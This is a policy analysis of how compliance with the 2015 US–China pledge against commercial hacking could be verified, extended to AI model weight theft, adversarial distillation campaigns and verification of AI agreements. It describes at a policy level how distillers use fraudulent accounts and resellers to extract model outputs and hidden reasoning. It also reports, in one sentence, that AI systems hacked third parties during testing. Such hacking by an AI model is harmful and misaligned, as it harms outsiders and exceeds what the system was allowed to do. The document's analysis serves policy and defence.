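To show that China had broken the pledge, an accuser would need evidence of four things.

| What the accuser must show | Typical evidence | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke in and stole business secrets | Malware, login records, data leaving the network | The break-in often, the theft less often |
| Which group did it | Tools, servers and habits that recur across victims | Usually |
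| A government conducted or knowingly supported it | Orders, payments, employment records | Seldom |
| The government meant to help companies | Instructions, or delivery of the files to a company | Almost never |

Investigators can identify hacking groups fairly well from technical evidence. FireEye said it accumulated small clues, such as the language settings in malware, the operators' working hours, and file paths that programmers had left inside their tools, but never found a "smoking gun". Hackers can plant such clues to frame someone else, but FireEye thought human error often exposes the trick.

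Evidence that a government is behind a hacking group gets stronger when the group attacks many kinds of victims. *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017) gives the example of hackers who spy on Southeast Asian legislatures, Chinese dissidents in California and the US government. Hardly anyone except Beijing would pay for spying on all three. A group that steals only from companies is harder to tie to a government because its choice of victims offers no such clue.

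Even a group that is clearly Chinese may not be working for the state. FireEye had strong indications that the 72 groups in its 2016 study were based in China or served Chinese interests, but it doubted that they all received the same direction from the government. China's hackers included soldiers, contractors, criminals and "patriotic hackers", who join in during territorial disputes and can be impossible to distinguish from government forces. Clapper told the senators that he did not know how much of the theft the Chinese government orchestrated.

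The purpose of a theft is the hardest thing to establish, because the decisive evidence is in the thief's instructions or the recipient's files. Occasionally, evidence of the purpose appears in the market. At the same hearing, Senator Jeff Sessions described a company from an allied country that had bid for a contract against a Chinese competitor. He said the Chinese side had obtained all the company's bid data online. Michael Rogers, the NSA director, confirmed that such things had been happening. But a competitor can also guess a price or learn it from a bribed employee, and a stolen design may take years to appear in a product.

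American officials admitted these gaps. In his annual report to Congress in February 2016, *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, Clapper (2016) promised to monitor China's compliance. He wrote that private experts had detected limited intrusions from China but had "not verified state sponsorship" or the commercial use of stolen data (quoted in Schneier, 2016, *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*). In January 2017, Clapper and colleagues still had no confirmation of commercial use.

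Washington could punish hackers without proving that a government was behind them. Obama said at the White House that his sanctions were aimed at people and organisations, not governments, and that he could use them wherever he had proof of an attack on an American company. Prosecutors could also bring criminal charges without alleging a government link. In the Boyusec case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three men over hacking between 2011 and May 2017, a period that included more than a year and a half under the pledge. The prosecutor Soo Song said state sponsorship was "not an element or subject" of the indictment, according to PYMNTS, a payments-news site, so prosecutors did not have to prove the men's suspected link to the MSS.

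Invented numbers can show how doubts about each element compound. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that hackers stole business secrets, 90 percent sure which group did it, 70 percent sure that an agency was behind the group, and 50 percent sure that the agency wanted to help companies. If each figure assumes that the earlier findings are right, the chance that the theft broke the pledge is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 30 percent. Identifying the group with certainty would raise this only to 33 percent, while proof of a commercial purpose would double it to 60 percent. Better technical forensics would therefore have done little to settle whether China was complying.

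Officials could still be confident that China was cheating even if they couldn't prove it in any one case. If investigators had ten such thefts and the doubts about each were independent, the chance that none of them broke the pledge would be only about 3 percent. The doubts are linked, however, because a single policy in Beijing, such as stealing only for the armed forces, could explain all ten. Still, this reasoning helps explain why Rosenstein relied on the pattern of APT10's victims when he had no Chinese company to name as the recipient.

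### What does a fall in detected intrusions mean?

Washington could also ask whether Chinese hacking as a whole was falling, which does not require proof about any single theft. But investigators count only the intrusions they detect:

detected intrusions = real intrusions × share detected

Suppose detected intrusions fall from 60 a month to 6, roughly the same proportional drop as in FireEye's study. If investigators were detecting half of all intrusions at the start, the real number was then 120 a month. Estimating the real number at the end requires knowing how well the hackers were hiding by then.

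| Share detected at the end | Real intrusions at the start | Real intrusions at the end | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unchanged) | 120 | 12 | Down 90% |
| 25% (half as much) | 120 | 24 | Down 80% |
| 5% (a tenth as much) | 120 | 120 | None |

Nobody knows what share of intrusions investigators were catching at the start, but the percentages in the last column do not depend on it. If they had been catching one in five, there would have been 300 intrusions a month at the start and 30, 60 or 300 at the end. Detection can also improve, for instance because companies buy better security software. If the share caught had doubled, the real fall would have been 95 percent.

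The table suggests that a drop in the detection rate alone could not easily explain a very large fall in detected intrusions. To hide an unchanged campaign, hackers would have to go from being caught half the time to being caught one time in twenty, and dozens of separate groups would have to manage this at about the same time. Porter admits that FireEye may have missed intrusions and that Chinese groups may have become stealthier, but he thinks the old level of theft could almost certainly not have continued without some security company or victim noticing. He is probably right. It is much harder to say how much hacking remained. If the detection rate halved, there were still twice as many intrusions as the count suggested, and the pledge did not permit even a reduced level of theft.

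Several kinds of evidence could show which row of the table is closest to the truth, including intrusions discovered late. If hackers had merely become harder to catch, investigators should keep finding intrusions from the months that had looked quiet.

Another is the hackers' equipment. Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, wanted investigators to watch for changes in the servers and other systems hackers use to launch attacks, as well as in the attacks themselves. A group is probably still working if its known intrusions fall while it builds new, better-hidden systems, but it has more likely cut back or gone elsewhere if it keeps its old tools and appears less often. FireEye saw some of both patterns.

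The most direct test would compare two independent lists of intrusions, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of 20 break-ins from secret sources. If private firms have separately found 10 of them, the firms are detecting about half of all intrusions, and if they have found only one, about 5 percent. The method overestimates the share when careless hackers are easy for everyone to catch, but it would easily distinguish the first row of the table from the last. The US government had the material for such a comparison but does not seem to have published one.

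### Late discoveries and missing victims

The typical breach that came to light in 2014 had gone undiscovered for 205 days. If Chinese intrusions took as long to find, most of those that began after early November 2015 would still have been undiscovered at the end of May 2016, when FireEye's count stopped. Mandiant found that APT1 had kept its access to one network for far longer, 1,764 days. An intrusion of that length beginning on the day of the pledge would have lasted until July 2020, three and a half years after Obama left office. Mandiant called all its APT1 figures lower bounds because it thought it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity.

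Because of these delays, a count should be more accurate if it is repeated later. Recounting the same months a few years later would have shown how much FireEye missed at first, though the company does not appear to have published a recount. But a government deciding whether to impose sanctions can't wait five years for better data.

A private security firm's data is also skewed toward the kinds of companies that hire it. Porter argues that FireEye's experience was representative because its American customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. That is good coverage of large companies, but much weaker evidence about their small suppliers. Porter concedes that hackers could have moved to companies that did not pay for outside security, or stolen American secrets from partners and subsidiaries abroad.

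In the arithmetic above, if hackers move half their break-ins to companies that nobody is watching, the share detected falls by half, even if the hackers are no stealthier. APT10's attacks had a similar effect because they came through a contractor's network that the target's own security firm was not guarding.

### The cost of showing the evidence

Intelligence agencies can sometimes see what private firms cannot, such as an order to a hacker or a message passing stolen files to a company. But if an agency publishes such a message, the other side learns which channel is insecure and will probably stop using it. Revealing the best evidence of government involvement and motive therefore often does the most damage to future intelligence gathering. Lawyers at Akin Gump predicted within days of the pledge that Washington might not always want to document its proof.

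Harold and colleagues cite the 2014 hacking of Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. News reports later said that the NSA had already been inside North Korean networks, which would explain why officials were so sure. Those officials had asked outsiders to take their word for it. Harold and colleagues doubt that anyone can close this gap in confidence between officials who have read the secret evidence and fair-minded people who haven't. The gap also makes it easier for an accused government to deny everything without sounding ridiculous.

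Private firms have a milder version of the same problem. They publish more than governments do, but Harold and colleagues found that they were not much more open about the evidence behind their conclusions. Exposing a hacking tool can also lead hackers to replace it, which makes their next intrusion harder to detect.

### Mussington's missing framework

David Mussington, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, wrote a paper on the pledge less than two months after it was made. He asked what kind of agreement it was if neither side sought to verify it. He saw little reason to believe, as some people had assumed, that the governments had privately settled how to judge compliance.

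He proposed an explicit compliance framework, with agreed facts and definitions and a procedure for discussing disputes. It would include a record of how hackers behaved before and after the agreement, and a total of the losses of companies whose secrets they had stolen, which might help those companies claim compensation. The two countries' computer emergency teams, which handle serious security incidents, would exchange technical data. He expected private firms to provide the baseline if there was no such framework, and they largely did.

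Agreed rules would have been especially useful for intrusions that began before 25 September 2015. Mussington thought a framework could keep the discovery of them from damaging relations while Beijing brought its hackers under control. The governments could, for example, have set a date by which every old backdoor had to be removed, and treated any still active after that as a breach. The agreement set no such date, and Harold and colleagues thought Chinese leaders could well argue that only a theft begun after the pledge should count as a breach.

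In his four-page paper, Mussington wanted a procedure for the discussion, "if not resolution", of disputes. He did not say who would decide when China rejected American evidence, which is the hardest part. A shared definition of theft is useful, but the two governments could still disagree about who had committed it.

### Private companies as verifiers

By June 2016, private companies were already publicly judging whether China was keeping the pledge. On the day FireEye released its study, a Reuters story in Fortune reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be complying, while the administration was still assessing compliance. Porter, who was FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, argued a year later that future agreements could rely on such firms.

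Porter thought private companies could publish evidence that governments would have to keep secret, and could show the overall trend. Without that evidence, he thought, a few ambiguous break-ins could have dominated American politics even while China was mostly complying. He also cited an internal FireEye study that found Chinese spying on Western companies in genetic research had fallen dramatically after the pledge, although Beijing's five-year plan still gave the field priority. Porter wanted firms to inform governments, not enforce agreements. Whether to accuse another country is a political decision. He pointed out that parties to arms-control treaties often accuse one another of violations without abandoning the treaty.

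Porter's evidence shows why that decision can't rest on a count of intrusions. He wrote that FireEye had seen growing collection of business intelligence, "probably to aid Chinese competitors during negotiations". The pledge covers "confidential business information" as well as technology, so if a government agency was behind this, it was close to a clear breach. Porter still treated the agreement as a success because the scale of theft had fallen and FireEye had not seen hackers take unambiguously civilian technology. That is a reasonable test of whether the agreement was useful, but it is a lower standard than the one in the text.

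He also said that a group called APT3 had broken into a satellite-technology company in early 2016, and he classed the case with thefts of defence and dual-use technology that governments have long tolerated. Researchers identify APT3 with the Boyusec hackers, so the victim was probably Trimble, whose files prosecutors later described as valuable to a commercial competitor. FireEye had apparently detected the intrusion and attributed it to the right group, but it did not present the case as a possible breach of the pledge.

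The Chinese government would have little reason to trust these companies. Harold and colleagues note that many American security firms employ former NSA staff. Beijing had rejected Mandiant's APT1 report, and FireEye, which owned Mandiant, was now assessing whether China was keeping the pledge. FireEye also had a commercial interest in finding Chinese hackers, so Beijing could hardly count on its next report being as favourable as the one in 2016.

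This distrust did not matter much when an American company reported that Chinese hacking had fallen, because Washington was the side that needed convincing and American officials were willing to believe an American company. But an accusation works only if the accused government accepts it or at least fears that others will. Porter's proposal works reasonably well for reassuring Washington but gives Beijing no reason to accept a finding against itself.

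### Could China check on the United States?

China had no reliable way to tell whether the United States was keeping the pledge. According to Harold and colleagues, Chinese hackers hid their work less well than American ones, and China was worse at detecting intrusions and at identifying who was responsible. China often complained of American attacks but had produced no evidence of specific intrusions by the US government. China's cybersecurity industry was still new, although it could have hired experts from countries such as Israel or Russia.

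Beijing had learned a great deal about the NSA from Edward Snowden's documents, but the leak did not give it a way to keep monitoring the agency. To prove an American breach, China would also have needed evidence that the NSA was stealing secrets to help American companies. American companies might have unintentionally helped China, since any firm that learned the NSA was passing secrets to its competitor would have had good reason to complain.

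The imbalance was tolerable in 2015 because China did not much fear this kind of theft. Harold and colleagues interviewed Chinese officials and experts that May, and none claimed the United States stole for economic gain. But several said a meaningful agreement would be difficult unless China became better at attribution. A country that can't identify hackers itself may also doubt that anyone else can, so China's weakness gave it another reason to dismiss American evidence.

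### A finding both sides would accept

Harold and colleagues, writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, concluded that a serious agreement needs a way to establish violations that both governments trust. It would have to identify some intrusions with so little doubt that the guilty side would admit responsibility and act, even if it missed most others.

One option was a permanent US–China body that would investigate hacking accusations jointly. Two senior Chinese interviewees had suggested a similar working group, which could examine claims from either side and agree on who was responsible. Governments find it harder to reject a conclusion that their own experts helped to write. But the Chinese members would probably not be free to find against the PLA, and the Americans' technical superiority might leave the Chinese members with little to do. Since Chinese hackers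 were easier to catch, nearly all the cases might concern China, which Beijing would find humiliating.

Involving other countries might help with verification. One interviewee proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model, but another objected that far more people use the internet than work in nuclear plants. Beijing might also see little difference between American experts and experts from America's friends.

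A more unusual idea was for Washington to teach China how to attribute attacks. In return, China would accept common standards of evidence and prosecute hackers identified under them. The interviewees liked the idea. As a loose precedent, the United States had encouraged other nuclear powers to adopt the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of its own weapons. Most of the teaching material could come from private firms' methods, so the NSA would not have to reveal its secrets.

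The obvious risk is that Chinese hackers would learn how they are detected. Harold and colleagues accepted this but thought the loss would be modest, since China already denied responsibility despite considerable evidence. If the hackers took extra precautions, each intrusion would also require more resources, so there might be fewer of them. Harold and colleagues still preferred a neutral investigator. Washington would have to make concessions too, such as no longer leaking accusations against China when the investigator had cleared China, or perhaps even when the investigator had reached no conclusion.

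These proposals were part of a plan to protect critical infrastructure, under which neither country would attack or spy on the other's power grids and banks. An investigator who found Chinese government hackers inside an American power grid would not need to establish their purpose, because their presence alone would be a violation. Under the 2015 pledge, whether a hack is a violation depends on its purpose, so a joint body could have agreed on who broke into Trimble, and perhaps on who paid them, without agreeing on whether China had broken its promise.

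## Does the 2015 pledge cover the theft or copying of AI models?

If a Chinese intelligence agency hacked into an American AI company, copied a model and gave it to a Chinese competitor, China would be breaking the 2015 pledge. But in 2026 Washington has mostly accused Chinese companies of putting millions of questions to American models and training their own models on the answers. The pledge probably does not cover that.

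### Two ways to take a model

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights, and whoever copies the file of weights has the model. Mahmood (2026), in the America First Policy Institute brief *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, cites an estimate that a single large training run cost as much as $400 million in 2024. Intruders could try to steal the weights with the methods APT1 used on manufacturers. OpenAI says a Chinese group called SweetSpecter has been trying to get into its systems by spear phishing since at least 2024.

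It is unclear whether anyone has stolen a leading AI company's model weights, though Mahmood reports that some insiders believe foreign states do so regularly. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023, but that case did not involve model weights.

A developer can distill a strong AI model without breaking into any computer system, by sending it questions and using the answers to train a weaker model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that the strong model can also write practice material, show its reasoning, filter errors out of training data and grade the weaker model's attempts. The weaker model learns to imitate some of the strong model's abilities, but the developer doesn't get a copy of the strong model through this process.

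Distillation is often legitimate. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about competitors doing it without permission. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' answers to build "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic restricts access to its Claude models by region.

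### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI told a House committee that accounts linked to employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had got round its access restrictions. The accounts had hidden the origin of their queries by sending them through other companies' services, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

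MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It argues that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for its R1 model. But DeepSeek had less than one percent of the exchanges, which at the same average length would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. Anthropic's figures are therefore much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek.

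The White House joined in on 23 April, when a memo from Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, but he gave no details of how the government knew (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). By then Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions in six weeks.

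The most detailed official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published on 8 September 2026. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The advisory may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3, but it doesn't say so.

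Large-scale unauthorised distillation very probably happened. Three American companies reported similar campaigns, although they compete with the firms they accuse and want government help against them. CNAS also found some support for their claims in China, quoting Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It is harder to know how much the distillation helped, because measuring the benefit would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data.

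Beijing has responded much as it did to accusations of hacking. Its embassy in Washington called the April charges "pure slander" (Uren, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). After the September advisory, the foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) treats Anthropic's complaint as part of a campaign to discredit Chinese AI.

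American companies are also vulnerable to accusations of hypocrisy, as Washington was after the Snowden leaks. Johnson notes that they built their models largely from other people's writing, collected from the internet, and that critics are suing them for taking it without consent or payment.

### A sanctions bill, but no sanctions

In the April memo, the US government promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department also sent Beijing a démarche, a formal diplomatic complaint. Uren thought the plan resembled the ineffective measures Washington had used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft.

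The main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April, a week after Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it. It would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill does not seem to have gone further, as Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A newer, milder bipartisan bill would have a federal standards agency write guidance, as Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

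The administration could act without Congress by adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. It had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), and it appears not to have done so since.

Listing might not achieve much anyway. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, but according to the September advisory it had distilled billions of tokens from American models by the middle of 2026. CNAS explains that this was possible because the Commerce Department does not count answering a query over the internet as exporting a controlled item. On 20 November, a joint report from two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) still recommended that Washington impose costs on "illicit extraction".

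### Applying the 2015 wording

The words "trade secrets or other confidential business information" almost certainly cover a stolen weights file, because the file is expensive to make, few people have access to it, and its value depends on competitors not having it. The exception is weights that a company publishes. Researchers linked to the PLA ignored Meta's rules on use when they adapted its Llama model for military intelligence, but they did not steal a secret, because Meta lets anyone download the model.

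Distillation is much harder to call theft. An AI company sells its model's answers to the public, so a customer who buys millions of them has not obviously taken anything confidential. American trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. But the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the computer-crime statute.

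The case for calling distillation theft is strongest when it targets hidden reasoning. Many American developers conceal the steps their models work through before answering, and distillers write prompts designed to extract them. Someone who uses a false account to do this is taking information that the developer kept secret.

Breaking a company's terms of service is, alone, a poor test of theft. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports the same objection to H.R. 8283, on the grounds that such terms are private contracts that differ between companies and often change. If breaching them counted as theft under the pledge, an American company could change China's international commitments by revising its terms.

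Even if distillation is theft, the pledge covers only theft that governments "conduct or knowingly support". The main accusations do not include a claim that a Chinese agency ran the campaigns. The September advisory says only that they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which alleges knowledge but not support. The House committees report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing sustain leading Chinese developers. But a government can support a company without supporting its distillation. The démarche may matter because officials who keep subsidising a company after a formal complaint can no longer claim to be unaware of the distillation.

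The intent clause is also hard to apply to the theft of model weights, because a general-purpose model can both answer a shop's customers and help an army. CNAS reports that a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses a DeepSeek model. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest model could write complete hacking tools by itself. A Chinese agency that stole weights could plausibly say it wanted them for defence, even if it later shared them with companies.

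American officials have made that excuse easier to use. The memo and H.R. 8283 both treat distillation as a threat to national security. The more they describe AI models as military assets, the more stealing those models looks like the national-security espionage that the pledge allows.

| Act | Main difficulty | Under the 2015 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| MSS hackers steal weights for a Chinese company | Proving who received them | Banned |
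| PLA hackers steal weights for military use | None | Allowed |
| An agency steals weights for both purposes | Proving intent | Arguably banned |
| An employee carries out trade secrets by hand | No hacking involved | Not covered |
| A company distils while officials look on | No proof of support; may not be theft | Probably not covered |
| A company distils on an agency's orders to gain customers | May not be theft | Unclear |

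### Has either government invoked the pledge?

Neither government seems to have publicly invoked the 2015 pledge in the dispute over AI models. The September advisory cites broken terms of use and lost American leadership. Chinese officials have denied the accusations without mentioning the pledge. The US government may not have raised it because it fits distillation poorly, or because there is no public proof that the Chinese government was involved.

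The pledge's status is therefore uncertain. Neither side has publicly withdrawn from it, but they last restated it together in October 2017. Some Americans now want to drop the rule that bars US agencies from stealing for companies. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) argues that the reasons for the rule no longer hold, because American security increasingly depends on private companies' technology. If Washington took this advice, it would give up the distinction between spying for national security and stealing for companies, which it spent years persuading Beijing to accept.

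### Would a new pledge work better?

A pledge written for AI models could remove some of the 2015 pledge's ambiguities. The two governments could ban hacking to steal model weights, whatever the purpose, so that nobody would have to prove why the thief wanted them. For distillation, they could borrow the definition that critics of H.R. 8283 prefer, which requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They could also require each government to stop a company on its territory from stealing or copying models once the government had received evidence of it. That would settle whether tolerating a known offender counts as supporting it.

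Beijing would find such a duty harder to evade than a promise about hackers, because the accused companies are well-known businesses that sell their models openly, while the hackers of 2015 were anonymous. China may also come to want protection for itself. The House committees cite reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would give Chinese developers more secrets to protect.

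The US government might be the first to object to a ban on stealing weights for any purpose, because its agencies would have to give up stealing Chinese military models, which the 2015 intent clause allows. Enforcement would also need to be more reliable. A 90 percent fall in intrusions was a good result when hackers were stealing price lists and designs one company at a time, but a single undetected theft of weights could give the thief the most valuable thing an AI company owns. The thief would have to break in again to steal the next model, though, which would give the victim another chance to detect the intrusion.

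Distillation is also hard to spot, because its queries can look like ordinary use. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out to about 27 interactions a day per account, fewer than a busy programmer might make. CNAS describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that mix distillers' queries with those of ordinary customers. Some American cloud companies also promise not to show a model's developer what customers ask it, so the developer may see only part of a campaign.

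CNAS would rely on threats, as Washington did in 2015. It proposes sanctioning the resellers first, warning Beijing and the named developers what conduct would lead to sanctions, and then sanctioning the developers if they continue. This threat could be serious for companies that want foreign customers and American chips. But Uren expects Chinese developers to work hard to get around any countermeasures because AI is so valuable to them.

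American companies can also make distillation less effective without needing Beijing's consent. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. These defences seem to be having some effect. Z.AI delayed its next flagship model, which it had planned to release in November, and an unnamed source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed the delay partly on better safeguards.

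Safeguards make a promise from Beijing less necessary against distillation than it was against hacking. A new pledge could still lead to action against companies that get past the safeguards, but that would depend on China answering requests like the one it ignored about Boyusec.

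## Would AI commitments be easier or harder to verify?

Limits on very large training runs would be easier to verify than the 2015 pledge, because such runs need thousands of scarce chips and the biggest need buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. Bans on stealing models, hiding accidents or letting programs choose targets would be harder to verify, because breaking them requires nothing as easy to see.

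| Promise | What someone would have to observe | Who could observe it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stealing models | Weights leaving a company's network, and a government's part in it | The victim, security firms, intelligence agencies | The victim still has its model, and the thief can use the copy in private |
| Reporting AI incidents | An incident that a government knew about and did not report | Outside victims, employees, regulators | Damage confined to the developer's own systems |
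| Keeping humans in charge of certain weapons decisions | How a command system reaches its decisions | Military staff, spies | Military secrecy; the weapon looks the same either way |
| Limiting or pausing large training runs | Chips, data centres and what the chips compute | Satellites, inspectors, monitoring devices, employees | Undeclared chips, or false records of what declared chips did |

### Stolen models

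Checking a promise not to steal model weights would be much like checking the 2015 pledge. It would again be hard to attribute a theft and, unless the new promise dropped the intent clause, to establish the motive. A company can guard one known file more closely than a manufacturer can guard thousands of documents, but the file is still small enough to steal. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, and APT1 took more than six times as much from a single organisation.

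Verification becomes harder once a model has been stolen. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett also argues that a country that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Washington could therefore catch Beijing with a stolen model and demand its deletion, but never be able to confirm that every copy was gone.

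### Unreported incidents

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official wording from both sides. That wording does not oblige anyone to use the channel, so there is little to verify yet. A duty to report would need a definition of an incident and a deadline.

Even with a duty to report incidents, a government's silence could mean either that it had nothing to report or that it was hiding something. An accuser would have to learn about a hidden incident independently, which is possible when an AI system harms an outsider. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes disclosures in summer 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. The hacked companies could have reported the attacks themselves.

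If a model misbehaves only inside its developer's network, perhaps only the staff will know. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with this at home by having companies disclose evidence about risks and letting government bodies check it. But a foreign government has no such access, so Beijing and Washington would each have to rely on what the other's officials chose to share.

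### Humans and weapons

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two countries had already reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on that earlier agreement with an official dialogue about military AI.

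A promise of human control is probably the hardest of these commitments to check. A missile battery looks the same from orbit whether an officer or a program authorises the launch, and an army could switch from one to the other with a software update. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second would arguably keep the promise while exercising little control. Inspectors would have to study the command system and watch its crew at work, and this would teach a rival how to defeat the system.

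The 2015 pledge was easier to check in this respect, because hackers left traces on the victim's own computers. A broken promise about weapons may leave no trace abroad until someone uses them. Counting AI chips would not help much. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military uses. However, neither government has an obvious reason to want a computer program to start a nuclear war, so this promise may need less checking than the others.

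### What a training limit would require

Baker and colleagues focus on activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Under their scheme, owners would declare their chips and what they use them for. Verifiers would then check that the declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that nobody has used the declared chips for anything else, and that no large collections of undeclared chips exist.

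A sensible cheat would choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, the cheat would build the data centre and have a 30 percent chance of being caught.

Researchers have made some progress on combining methods to close such gaps. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten methods and grouped them by the conditions under which they could be used. For instance, they separated methods that any country could use from outside and methods that need the other side's permission. A year later Baker and colleagues assembled more than 20 mechanisms into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. The layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between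 chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. In 2015 Washington had mainly intelligence work, with help from private firms.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Who has bought large numbers of them | Feasible while few factories make them |
| Finding chips already sold | Where they are now | Partial; smuggled and military chips are the main gaps |
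| Satellites and power monitoring | Where the largest data centres are | Available now |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a building contains | Available now, if the host agrees |
| Security features in chips | Which programs the chips ran | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the work matches the declaration | Laboratory tests and small pilots |
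| Cryptographic proofs | Which model produced an answer | Working prototype, very expensive to run |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Available now; reliability unknown |

### Tracking chips

A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. These factories depend on a few suppliers for specialised memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett therefore thinks new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a proposal under which factories and large buyers would register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The blog compares this to how governments have regulated ordinary foods for decades.

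Registration does not help find chips that have already been smuggled, since these may have no records. Both governments may also keep chips at secret military sites and refuse to let anyone count them.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares ways to check where an exported chip has gone. In-person visits are effective but take a lot of labour. A video tour takes less, but the host could stage it or generate the footage with AI. Another method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, since the network may be busy.

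### Watching data centres

One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A hundred thousand of them would need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect, whereas the hackers of Unit 61398 needed only an office building.

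The contrast is weaker for smaller sites. Five thousand H100s would still count as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition, but they draw only 3.5 megawatts, as much as many factories use. Satellites and electricity records are therefore good for finding the biggest data centres but much less useful for proving that a country has no others.

Both countries have satellites, so each could watch the other's data centres. That would improve on the 2015 pledge, which China had few ways to check.

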